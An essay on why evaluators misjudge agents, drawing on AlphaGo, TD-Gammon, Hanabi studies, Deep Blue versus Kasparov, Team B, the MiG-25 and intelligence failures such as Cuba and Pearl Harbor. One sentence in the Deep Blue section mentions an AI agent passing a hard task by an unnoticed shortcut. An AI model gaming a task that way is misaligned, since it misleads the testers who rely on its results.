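Even a sound rule will mislead an evaluator who applies it to an agent with a different objective. Commentators often judge a Go position by counting points, but AlphaGo chose the moves most likely to win, regardless of the margin. A member of DeepMind's team explained this on the broadcast of game 2, and agreed that a slow-looking move suggested AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high.

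Suppose that an agent can choose between two moves near the end of a game.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 97% |
| Margin of a win | 1 point | 10 points |
| Loss in points, compared with the other move | 9 | 0 |
| Loss in chance of winning | 0 | 2 percentage points |

Suppose an agent can play move A, which loses one game in a hundred, or move B, which loses three. If it plays A, a commentator who counts points records a loss of nine, but the same commentator would find nothing wrong with B. The count is correct in both cases, and it would be the right way to judge an agent trying to win by as much as possible. An evaluator therefore has to know the agent's goal before calling either move a mistake.

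This error grows as the agent's position improves. An agent that is far ahead can give up many points for a little more safety, so to evaluators who count points, it seems to play worst when its win is most secure. Commentators know that human professionals also play safe when they lead, but they recognise safe play only if they realise who is leading. In game 1, commentators in the documentary call one of AlphaGo's moves a clear mistake, then count the score and are shocked to find AlphaGo well ahead. The lead doesn't prove that the move was sound, but it does mean that they had misjudged the position when they criticised the move.

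If an agent's objective explains its slack moves, they should appear when it is ahead and disappear when the game is close, and an evaluator can check whether they do. The objective doesn't explain Move 37, because AlphaGo played it early in an even game, when it had no lead to protect. So the commentators' mistake there was in their rule about the fifth line.

### Backgammon openings

Backgammon experts had a similar dispute in the 1990s, and they had a better way to settle it. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had built TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result.

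At the time, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 usually "slotted". They used the 1 to move a single piece to their five-point, a valuable point on their own side, and hoped to cover it with a second piece on the next turn. The opponent can hit the lone piece with 15 of the 36 rolls, sending it back 20 steps. TD-Gammon rated it better to use the 1 to separate its two rearmost pieces. Experts at first rejected this because it gave up the chance to make the five-point quickly.

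Players could test slotting against TD-Gammon's preferred play with rollouts, in which a player or program finishes the game many times from each position and compares the average results. TD-Gammon's play did better for 4-1 and 5-1, and tournament players largely stopped slotting with those rolls. With 2-1 the two plays are about equally good, and many players still slot.

Go professionals also changed their habits after AlphaGo. DeepMind (2017) quotes the world champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that no move is impossible to play any more. Adoption by itself is weaker evidence that a move is good than a rollout is, because players may copy the move because of the program's reputation. One amateur admits that players at his level dropped certain openings because they had heard the openings were now bad, though they couldn't see why. KataGo's developer thinks the new openings matter little in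 human games, where later mistakes outweigh such small advantages.

### Can weaker judges recognise better work?

Redmond was a professional, and the backgammon experts were among the best in the world. A less skilled evaluator starts with worse rules. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested how this affects people's judgement of others. In their third study, 84 Cornell students took a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, they invited back the 17 students in the lowest-scoring quarter and the 19 in the highest-scoring quarter. Each student estimated how many answers were right on five other students' tests, which were chosen to reflect the whole range of scores.

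The weaker students graded less accurately. The correlation between their grades and the true scores averaged 0.37, against 0.66 for the stronger students, and they were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, against 1.8. Grading also didn't correct their estimates of their own scores. On average, they placed their scores at the 61st percentile before grading and the 65th afterwards, which was not a significant change, while their true position was the 10th. The stronger students raised their estimate from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their true position at the 89th.

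People may misjudge stronger work because they grade it by comparing the answers with their own. The weaker students answered 9.2 questions correctly on average but believed they had answered 12.9. If such a student marked an answer right only when it matched theirs, they would give a flawless test 9.2 points and conclude that its author did worse than they did. Real graders may be more generous. Kruger and Dunning reported the size of the errors but not their direction, so the study does not show that weak graders marked the best tests too low.

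Critics have disputed the wider claim, now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, that unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill. If everyone, whatever their ability, guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the lowest quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5 by definition, would seem to overestimate themselves by 52 points, and the highest quarter would seem to underestimate themselves by 22. The gaps in the grammar study were 51 and 19. Scientific American also objects that this method greatly exaggerates the overestimation. Other researchers found that the pattern depends on the task. When a task seems hard, everyone thinks they did badly compared with others, and the best performers misjudge themselves most.

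Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including both Kruger and Dunning, replied to these objections in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008). They corrected for the unreliability of the tests, used real exams and debating tournaments, and offered incentives for accurate answers. They report that poor performers still overestimated themselves. Whoever is right about self-assessment, the objections do not affect the grading result, because it compares students' grades for other people with those people's true scores. That result's main weakness is that it rests on 36 students and a difference that only just reaches statistical significance.

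Dunning has since extended the argument in a talk on what he calls the "predicament of the flawed evaluator". He argues that people often fail to recognise high competence or genius because they judge others' expertise with gaps in their own. The grammar study did not show whether poor judges rate others too high or too low. Dunning's argument implies that they rate the most able too low, which would happen if they graded others by their own answers. This does not mean that more expertise always helps. Students who know more grammar are better judges of it because English grammar has an agreed standard, but Redmond knew far more Go than the average viewer, and that knowledge led him to move the stone.

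### A disliked partner in Hanabi

In a 2021 experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, more experienced players of the cooperative card game Hanabi gave an unfamiliar agent worse ratings. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own. They exchange a limited number of hints and try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players have to work out why their partner gave a hint, so experienced players rely on shared conventions.

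Twenty-nine adults each played three games with each of two agents, SmartBot and Other-Play, without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed rules that a programmer had written. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with the score as reward), using a method designed to make it work well with unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

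Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot, which they trusted more, understood better and thought was the better Hanabi player. One participant scored 70 of a possible 75 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. All three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play also gave SmartBot that rating. Across all participants, higher scores went with slightly higher ratings of the team's play but had no significant relation to ratings of the agent's play.

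The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The experienced players knew more conventions for Other-Play to break. One player complained that they gave the agent information and it threw the card away anyway, and another said its "bad play" gave them a headache.

Participants had some reason to dislike Other-Play. In a cooperative game, a partner whose hints its teammates cannot interpret has a real defect, however well it plays with partners that understand it. An earlier learned agent called SAD averaged 24 points with a copy of itself but only 3 with other agents. Other-Play's designers had tried to prevent the private conventions that cause this gap, but some versions still used colour hints to mean that the partner should discard the fifth card. Participants could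 reasonably call Other-Play hard to work with, but their scores gave them much less reason to call it the worse player. However, each person played so few games, with no control for the luck of the cards, that a moderate difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

Newer studies have more participants. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment in which 241 people played Hanabi with agents that included SmartBot, several learned agents and one that chose its moves at random. Measures of the agent's own behaviour, such as how varied its actions were and how well it worked with other programs, predicted people's preferences better than the team's score did. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) adds a human partner, which the 2021 experiment lacked. Its 94 participants each played two rounds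 of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent, and filled in questionnaires designed to measure how cooperative a partner seems. This comparison lets researchers ask whether people mark down a learned agent because it is a machine or because they cannot follow how it plays.

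## Why errors and gaps in the evidence look like hidden skill

The Hanabi players who gave Other-Play low ratings saw actions they could not explain and attributed them to bad play. An evaluator who already believes that an agent is very able may see the same kind of action and overestimate the agent instead. The evaluator doesn't expect such an agent to blunder, so they look for a plan that would make the action sensible. In a complicated situation, a patient evaluator can usually find one, though a stranger action requires a deeper plan. The evaluator then credits the agent with having thought of that plan.

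Evaluators can use their opinion of an agent to interpret its behavior, and then mistakenly count that interpretation as further support for the opinion. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that a chess program is "deep", meaning that it sees things no human can, and otherwise thinks it merely strong. Both kinds of program make moves that the evaluator cannot explain in 3% of positions. Two thirds of a deep program's unexplained moves are insights and the rest are errors, while all of a merely strong program's are errors. When such a move appears, the chance that it is an insight is 0.8 × 2/3, or 53%, so the evaluator can reasonably lean that way. But both kinds of program were equally likely to make the move, so the evaluator should remain 80% sure that this one is deep. An evaluator who settles on "insight", and then reasons that only a deep program has insights, ends up 100% sure. A tester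 can make the same mistake with an AI agent that passed a hard task by a shortcut nobody noticed.

### Deep Blue's 44th move

The best-known example is the first game of the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, although popular accounts are neater than the evidence supports. By move 44 Kasparov had two pawns side by side, each two steps from becoming a queen. Deep Blue could have prolonged the game by moving its rook to f5, giving check. It moved the rook to d1 instead, which lost at once. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists one more move, a pawn advance by Kasparov, before the game ends.

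This was the random move that Campbell blamed on a bug. He told the statistician Nate Silver, for Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), that the program had fallen back on it after failing to select a move. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu had already described the bug in *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), and the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quotes the relevant pages. The bug, which involved how the program handled its time limits, had earlier made a smaller version of Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training game. The engineers had been looking for it for over a month, and one of them fixed it on the night after game 1. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), which also relies on Hsu's book, dates the repair to after game 4, but the quoted pages clearly place it after game 1.

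Kasparov's interpretation of the move is less certain. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), a review of Kasparov's book about the match, summarises Silver's version. Kasparov supposedly thought the machine had seen checkmate coming 20 or more moves ahead and was trying to delay it. According to Silver, Kasparov went over the position that night with his computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, and found that the check on f5 would have lost as well.

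That finding was probably correct. Grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 notes, reprinted in Friedel's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (2014), also include lines in which Kasparov wins after the check. But Deep Blue's position was lost, so every move would lose if one looked far enough ahead. Kasparov's team would have found a refutation of the check whether Deep Blue had seen that refutation, missed it or moved at random, so they could not infer from finding one which of these had happened.

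Even Robert Hyatt, the computer scientist who wrote the chess program Crafty, later reasoned in a similar way. At first he dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. Another contributor to the forum recalls that Hyatt compared such a bug to a coin landing on its edge, and suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see. That would have required an extremely deep search. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug once somebody quoted Hsu's book. He knew far more about chess programs than Kasparov did, but this may have made a deep search seem more plausible to him, because he knew how rarely a good program plays at random.

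Nautilus, citing Hsu's book, reports that some outside analysts thought the move was weak and others suspected an indirect strategy.

The claim that the bug helped Deep Blue win the match rests on the statement that Kasparov had concluded such counterintuitive play "must be a sign of superior intelligence". Finley (2012), writing for *Wired*, attributes this statement to Campbell, while the University of Houston attributes it to Silver. In another quotation from Silver's book, which MacSurfer (2012) reproduces, Campbell says only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Campbell also told Foo that nobody would know unless Kasparov said so himself.

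Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov said the move had no effect on his later play and called the idea ridiculous. According to Collins, Kasparov wrote in his 2017 book that he had dismissed the move as the inexplicable kind computers make when they are losing. He has an obvious interest in this version, since it makes him look less gullible. But it could be true even if his team spent an evening admiring the move. There is fair evidence that they looked for a deep reason behind it, and hardly any that this made him lose the match.

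### What impressed Kasparov in game 2

The good evidence that Kasparov overestimated Deep Blue comes from the second game and is unrelated to the bug. He had set a trap that usually worked against computers. He left pawns that a greedy program would take, which would let him counterattack. On moves 36 and 37, Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then put its bishop on e4, which prevented the counterattack. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", and he suggested during the match that a person might have intervened.

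Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, give a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue's first choice was to win material with its queen, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get too much in return. The program's log for move 37, which Hyatt reproduces, shows the value of the queen move falling from 55 hundredths of a pawn at one level of search to 32 at the next, where the bishop move replaced it at 37. The decision was good, and analysis by later engines largely supports it. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that the best programs of 2015 chose the same 36th move, although they rated the queen move as also winning if the bishop move followed.

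Deep Blue then made a real mistake, by coincidence also on move 44, moving its king to the wrong square. Kasparov resigned one move later. Analysts on the internet soon worked out that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent can't escape, though the Chessprogramming wiki calls the position only "possibly drawn". Kasparov had not looked for the draw because he assumed that a computer would never have allowed it. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have tried for it against a human.

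Kasparov took one excellent bishop move as evidence that Deep Blue did not make mistakes at all, and he could have known that this was wrong. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the consequences of the bishop move lay within the range of Deep Blue's search, and the perpetual check lay a few plies beyond it. A program of this kind can find everything important in one position and miss something decisive in the next, depending only on how many moves away it is. Resigning was also a poor decision, even if he was nearly sure that the machine had not erred, because it gained him nothing. Playing on would have taken some time and perhaps been undignified, but it could have gained him half a point if the machine had erred.

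Press accounts often merge the two games. Finley attaches the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise of an "incredibly refined move" to the random rook move, but Albert Silver connects the remark to game 2, where it makes sense. TIME suggests that a glitch produced the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating. The Conversation keeps the two episodes separate and treats the bug's influence as speculation. Readers of the merged accounts learn that Kasparov overrated a bug, and wrongly conclude that Deep Blue's best play was an accident.

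### Team B and the missing submarine detector

Unlike Kasparov, who had moves to interpret, intelligence analysts sometimes have to interpret the absence of something they expected to find. If they believe the adversary is capable, they may take that absence as a sign of concealment.

In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, thought the National Intelligence Estimates were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. In 1976 George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed to let three outside teams examine the data that the government's analysts had used. Two dealt with technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

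The team's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA has since released, describes the task as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates indicated. It says the organisers deliberately picked members known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence community's consensus. The members had at most twelve weeks, which they conceded was too short.

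Team B's main charge was that the estimates relied on mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans would. Team B called this "perhaps the single gravest cause" of the estimates' misunderstanding of Soviet objectives. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and so saw nuclear weapons as useful only as a deterrent. The estimates assumed that Soviet leaders thought the same. Team B argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win such a war, citing their military doctrine, their civil defence and more than 700 facilities hardened against nuclear attack.

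The report's discussion of submarine detection, by contrast, concerns what the Soviets could do. American missile submarines were hard to find in the open ocean, so they could be expected to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. A Soviet system that could track them would have upset the nuclear balance. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of developing one within ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets had been working hard since the mid-1960s on methods that did not rely on sound, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or its wake. Given that effort, the team wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It added that the Soviets might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more in the next few years.

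Finding a submarine without using sound is extremely hard, so a large Soviet programme that had not yet solved the problem would have produced what American intelligence saw, which was heavy spending and no working system. The spending was evidence that the Soviets were trying. Team B was confident in their competence, so it inferred that they might have succeeded in secret.

### When missing evidence counts

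Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence depends on how likely the evidence would be if the thing existed. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a state has a certain weapon, and d the chance that its adversary's intelligence would detect it. Assume for simplicity that there are no false sightings. If nobody detects anything, the probability that the weapon exists is

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p).

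For a weapon that seemed 30% likely to begin with, this gives the following results.

| Chance of detecting the weapon if it exists | Probability that it exists after nobody finds it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | 30% |

A search that finds nothing nearly rules out a weapon that is easy to see, but barely changes the probability of one that is easy to hide. The probability never rises above 30% in either case, because if seeing a weapon would have raised it, not seeing one must lower it or, at best, leave it unchanged.

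Repeated failures to find a hidden capability are evidence that it doesn't exist. If it would have a 10% chance of being detected each year, ten years without a sighting lower the probability that it exists from 30% to 13%, provided the years are independent. They may not be, because a method of concealment that works in the first year will probably work in the tenth. In that case, ten years without a sighting are little more evidence than one.

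By this standard, Team B was right to object to a confident forecast of Soviet failure. American intelligence acknowledged in its estimates that there were serious gaps in what it knew about Soviet research, so d was low and the lack of a sighting could not justify such a forecast. Team B fairly complained that the probability of Soviet success was "not zero", and it asked for a thorough review by neutral scientists. But Team B was wrong to treat the lack of a sighting as a reason to think that the Soviets had already deployed something.

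An absence can raise the probability of a capability only if it is more likely with the capability than without it. One absence that Team B observed might have met this condition. The Soviets had avoided a major commitment to the low-frequency listening technology then available for tracking submarines, and a navy with a secret alternative would have had less need of it. If such a navy would skip the listening system with probability 0.8, and a navy without an alternative with probability 0.4, skipping it would raise the chance of a secret system from 30% to 46%. But Team B itself gave another reason for the Soviets' choice, which was that they knew they were behind in acoustics and had put their research effort elsewhere. A navy in that position might skip the listening system with probability 0.7 even if its research had so far failed. With that figure in place of 0.4, the chance of a secret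 system rises only to 33%.

The report's section on the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, deals with a more informative absence of evidence. Team B wanted the estimates to take seriously the bomber's possible use against the United States, which would probably require refuelling in the air. Tanker aircraft are large and few places can hide a fleet of them, yet American intelligence had not seen a sizeable one. Team B acknowledged that this supported the view that the bomber was meant for targets in Europe and China. It replied that the Backfires seen so far had refuelling equipment, and that the Soviets could convert a transport aircraft into a tanker fairly quickly. These were reasonable points about what the Soviets might do later, but they did not change the evidence about the existing force.

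### Verdicts on Team B

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It approved of asking outsiders to criticise the estimates, and found that the two technical teams had contributed constructively. But it concluded that the choice of members for the team on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. It also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents, and found that the official estimate discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. The committee did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union.

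Its members disagreed about whether that was good enough. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for pushing the estimates towards a bleaker view. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that one-sided membership was natural in a test of whether the data could support a different conclusion. He compared it with a hypothetical panel of sceptics about the "missile gap", the large Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans had wrongly feared around 1960. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He added that the analysts had erred in the same direction for ten years, first doubting that the Soviets would build as many missiles as the United States and then that they would build many more.

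Moynihan and Wallop had a point about selecting a team of advocates, which can find weaknesses that a balanced committee would negotiate away. But such a team can show only that a case exists. Readers need to discount its conclusion, because a team picked for its sombre views would probably have reached a sombre conclusion from weaker evidence too.

Ten years later, Pipes defended the team's work in *Team B* (1986). He argued that American scientists had persuaded themselves that nuclear weapons had only one rational use, and that they ignored Soviet military journals in which officers discussed how to win a nuclear war. He also cited the accurate multiple-warhead missiles that the Soviets kept building after catching up with the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, still takes his side and says that Team B changed how the CIA assessed the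 Soviet threat. These arguments concern what Soviet leaders wanted, so they do little to support the passage on submarines, where the issue was what Soviet engineers had achieved.

Moynihan proposed judging each side by how well it predicted events, and Team B did badly on specific weapons. It expected perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, but Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, put the actual number at 235 in a 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, concluded in a 2003 essay for the CIA that virtually all of the team's criticisms of the estimate had proved wrong. The team's guess about non-acoustic systems had some basis, since some later Soviet attack submarines carried instruments for sensing another vessel's wake, but there is no public evidence that they ever threatened the American missile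 fleet as a whole. A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates had also been wrong, regularly overestimating from the mid-1970s how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces.

### The MiG-25

While Team B was at work, American intelligence had a rare chance to check a feared capability directly. Western analysts had been watching the MiG-25, a Soviet fighter, since the 1960s. They knew it had set speed records, and radar operators had tracked one over the Middle East at about 3.2 times the speed of sound. Photographs showed huge engines and large wings. On a light aircraft, wings that size would allow very tight turns, and many analysts concluded that the MiG-25 could outrun and outmanoeuvre any Western aircraft.

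On 6 September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 to Hakodate in Japan and asked for asylum. American and Japanese specialists took the aircraft apart. It was mostly heavy nickel steel, where the analysts had expected titanium, so it needed the large wings just to carry its own weight. It turned poorly and had a short range. Belenko said pilots were ordered to stay well below the speed that radar had recorded, because flying that fast ruined the engines. The radar track was accurate, but it came from one aircraft that had ruined its engines, and the analysts had taken its speed for normal performance.

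Kasparov's team had to explain an error, while the analysts had to fill a gap in their evidence. They could not determine the aircraft's weight from photographs and radar, so they assumed it was light, as a formidable opponent's aircraft would be. A heavy aircraft would have explained the same wings and engines equally well, so their assumption rested on what they already believed about Soviet engineering.

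Some observers also made the opposite mistake and underestimated Belenko's aircraft. They took the vacuum tubes in its electronics, which Western designers had largely replaced with transistors, as proof of backwardness. Others suggested that the Soviets had chosen tubes because they withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. This may have been another plan that observers invented after the fact, but tubes did have practical advantages. They tolerated heat and helped give the radar enough power to overcome jamming. The MiG-25 was a good design for its actual job of climbing fast and shooting down high-flying bombers and reconnaissance aircraft. Analysts had overestimated it more as a dogfighter than as an interceptor.

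### Unpredictable gadgets and obscure writers

Psychological research on why people attribute minds to things may help explain why they find hidden depth so readily. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010) proposed that people do this partly to feel that they understand and control those things. If so, people should see more of a mind in unpredictable things than in predictable ones. In one study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires. That is only a correlation, but in other experiments the researchers described gadgets, such as an alarm clock on wheels, as either predictable or unpredictable, and participants credited the unpredictable versions with more of a mind. A brain-imaging study found that thinking about such gadgets engaged regions that people also use when thinking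 about other people's minds. In a final study, participants who thought of something in human terms found it easier to understand and predict.

This fits the first reaction to a strange move, which is to ask what the agent was thinking. It does not show that people also think the agent is more competent. The questions were about things like intentions, consciousness and free will, and people who complain that their computer has a mind of its own rarely mean that it works well. Kasparov's suspicion that a human had intervened in game 2 is closer to what the experiments measured than Silver's story about game 1, although the move that made Kasparov suspicious was a good one.

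In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber asks why readers so often find a text profound because they have failed to understand it. He argues that people normally assume a speaker has something to convey that is worth the effort of working out. When they trust the speaker as an authority and still can't find the point, they tend to conclude that it is too deep for them. The effort they have already spent makes this conclusion more attractive. Admirers also count one another's respect for the author as further evidence, so a reputation can grow far beyond what any individual reader has understood.

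Sperber's readers go through the same steps as the evaluator at the start of this section, including the initial trust. However, Sperber ran no experiment to measure how strong the effect is. His argument also concerns people who are trying to communicate. It applies only by analogy to a chess move or a radar track, because an observer can't assume that these have a meaning, as a reader can with a philosopher's sentence.

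Neither work tests whether unexplained errors raise people's opinion of an agent's skill. The Hanabi experiment suggests that strange play alone does not, since Other-Play was hard to follow and people thought less of it. But they knew nothing about the agent beforehand, whereas Kasparov was facing a machine that had just outplayed him. If prior belief makes the difference, players who first heard that Other-Play was the strongest Hanabi program in the world should have been more likely to see skill in its discards.

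## Predicting an opponent from one's own reasoning

The analysts who studied the MiG-25 relied on their high opinion of Soviet engineers to fill gaps in their evidence. An evaluator can also fill such gaps by asking what they would do in the agent's place. This is mirror-imaging, and Team B accused the official estimates of Soviet aims of it. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) defines it as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. Heuer gives "if I were running the Indian Government" as a typical way to begin such reasoning.

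The evaluator begins by asking what they would do in the opponent's place. This is a reasonable start, and Heuer accepts that it may be the only option when an analyst has no insight into a foreign government's thinking, as long as nobody puts much confidence in the answer. The evaluator goes wrong by moving from "I would not do this" to "no rational government would do this" without learning anything new about the government. The evaluator then assumes that reports of the government doing it are mistaken and sets them aside.

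An analyst who dismisses reports one at a time can miss strong combined evidence. For example, an analyst might put a 5% chance on a state preparing an action that the analyst considers foolish. Five independent reports then arrive, each twice as likely to appear if the state is preparing the action as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds of 1 to 19 by 2⁵, or 32, which raises the probability to 32 / (32 + 19), or 63%. A single report raises it only to about 10%. If the analyst discards each report because the action still looks unlikely, the estimate will remain at 5% after the fifth.

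The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks that intelligence services failed to foresee. According to Heuer's summary, whenever reports of specific preparations contradicted the analysts' general assumptions about the enemy, the analysts kept their assumptions and did not re-examine them as the reports accumulated. Ben-Zvi concluded that such reports deserve more weight. His cases cannot show how much more, because all five were failures and so exclude any analysts who used the same reasoning to dismiss a false alarm.

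Mirror-imaging can distort judgements of capability as well as intent. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear bomb would be useful. In 1993 South Africa's president disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs.

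Evaluators who assume that an agent is as capable as they are will underestimate one that has found a better method and overestimate one that has made less progress. The assumption therefore does not consistently bias estimates up or down. Three cases from American intelligence illustrate this, although mirror-imaging explains some of them better than others.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September the CIA's Board of National Estimates completed a special estimate of the buildup's purpose. The analysts concluded that the Soviets wanted to protect Cuba's communist government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They acknowledged that Moscow would gain a considerable military advantage by also installing nuclear missiles that could reach the United States. But they thought Moscow was unlikely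 to do so, because it would break with Soviet practice and might provoke the invasion that Moscow wanted to prevent. On 14 October an American U-2 aircraft photographed the missile sites.

Sherman Kent, who headed the board, defended the estimate in a classified article in 1964. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) reassessed that defence in the CIA's own journal. Kent denied that his analysts had ignored evidence they disliked. An internal review had found only eight reports, among hundreds from Cuba, that pointed to possible strategic missiles, none of which was available before the board finished the estimate. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. The analysts therefore had no good direct evidence and had to reason from earlier Soviet behaviour, which had been cautious.

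This is a fair answer to the charge that the analysts discarded evidence, but a less convincing defence of how they filled the gaps in it. Kent wrote that no method of estimating can be expected to predict when an enemy will make a dramatically wrong decision, and added, "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake." In the same article he insisted that an analyst must see the world through the enemy's eyes. Smith thinks the analysts instead imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. They assumed that Soviet leaders knew how angry Americans were about Cuba, and Kent gives no indication in the article that anyone had checked this.

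Khrushchev did fear an American invasion of Cuba, as the analysts thought, and protecting the island seems to have been his main motive. But he expected that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. The analysts identified his goal but not the means he would choose, because he expected a different American reaction than they did.

A small calculation shows how much can depend on that forecast. Suppose that success is worth 1 to Khrushchev, failure costs him 2, and q is the probability that the United States will tolerate the missiles. The attempt is worthwhile if

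q × 1 > (1 − q) × 2,

that is, if q is greater than two thirds. An analyst who knows both of Khrushchev's values exactly but puts q at 10% will predict that he won't try. If Khrushchev puts it at 70%, he will. The analyst may even have the better estimate of q, as Kent's did, since President Kennedy blockaded Cuba and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. However, predicting Khrushchev's decision required Khrushchev's estimate.

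Kent could reply that one surprise does not prove the probability was wrong. But John McCone, the CIA's director, had told a group of senior officials on 10 August that he believed the Soviets would take the risk. Some participants later recalled that his arguments were unconvincing, so he may have been lucky, but his view shows that an American could imagine the decision.

Smith concludes that awareness of mirror-imaging is not enough to prevent it, since Kent himself had warned against it. He recommends structured methods, such as listing and testing each assumption. Listing the assumption about American anger might have led Washington to state its position to Moscow more explicitly, or at least the board to qualify its conclusion. Smith admits it is debatable whether this would have changed anyone's view of Khrushchev.

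### Pearl Harbor

One of Ben-Zvi's cases is the American belief in 1941 that Japan wanted to avoid war at all costs because it recognised the United States' military superiority. Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war. But an American oil embargo threatened to leave them unable to fight at all, and they hoped early victories would persuade the United States to settle. As in Cuba, the Americans knew something important about the other side's position and assumed the other side would draw the same conclusion from it as they would.

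They also underestimated what Japan's forces could do. In February 1941 the US Navy's chief, Admiral Harold Stark, advised the fleet's commander that aircraft needed water at least 75 feet deep to drop torpedoes successfully. Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep. In June the Navy withdrew this assurance because British and American torpedoes had run well in shallower water, but the battleships still had no protective nets in December. The Japanese had fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving too deep. The Navy based both the original limit and its correction on what Britain and the United States could do, a clear example of mirror-imaging applied to capability.

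Prejudice also led Americans to underestimate Japan, but in this case they assumed that the enemy was worse than themselves, whereas people who mirror-image assume that the enemy is much the same. In 1939, for example, the naval writer Fletcher Pratt told American readers that the Japanese made poor pilots because of defects in their eyesight and inner ears.

The two errors can be easier to separate when Americans had already performed the feat themselves. In a 1932 exercise, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, playing the attacker, brought two aircraft carriers close to Hawaii undetected and launched a mock raid early on a Sunday morning. An evaluator who credited Japan with American abilities would therefore have taken a carrier raid seriously. Some officers did, and in March 1941 two commanders in Hawaii warned of a dawn attack from carriers. Anyone who thought the Japanese incapable of such a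 raid was not mirror-imaging. The two errors can also combine, because an evaluator who thinks their own side is the best in the world may treat its limits as everyone's limits. The torpedo advice may have seemed safer for that reason.

### The missile gap

The fear of a "missile gap" rested on an overestimate. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1958 American estimators thought the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in service in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, they had cut their estimate for that year to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

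The early figures described what the Soviets could build, and Americans found it easy to assume that they would build it. The United States regarded long-range nuclear weapons as the core of its strategy and was developing several intercontinental missiles at once. An American planner with a working missile and a head start would have built as many as possible. But the first Soviet missile was enormous, took hours to fuel and stood on an exposed launch pad, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for better designs. Meanwhile they produced hundreds of shorter-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe and later, from Cuba, the United States.

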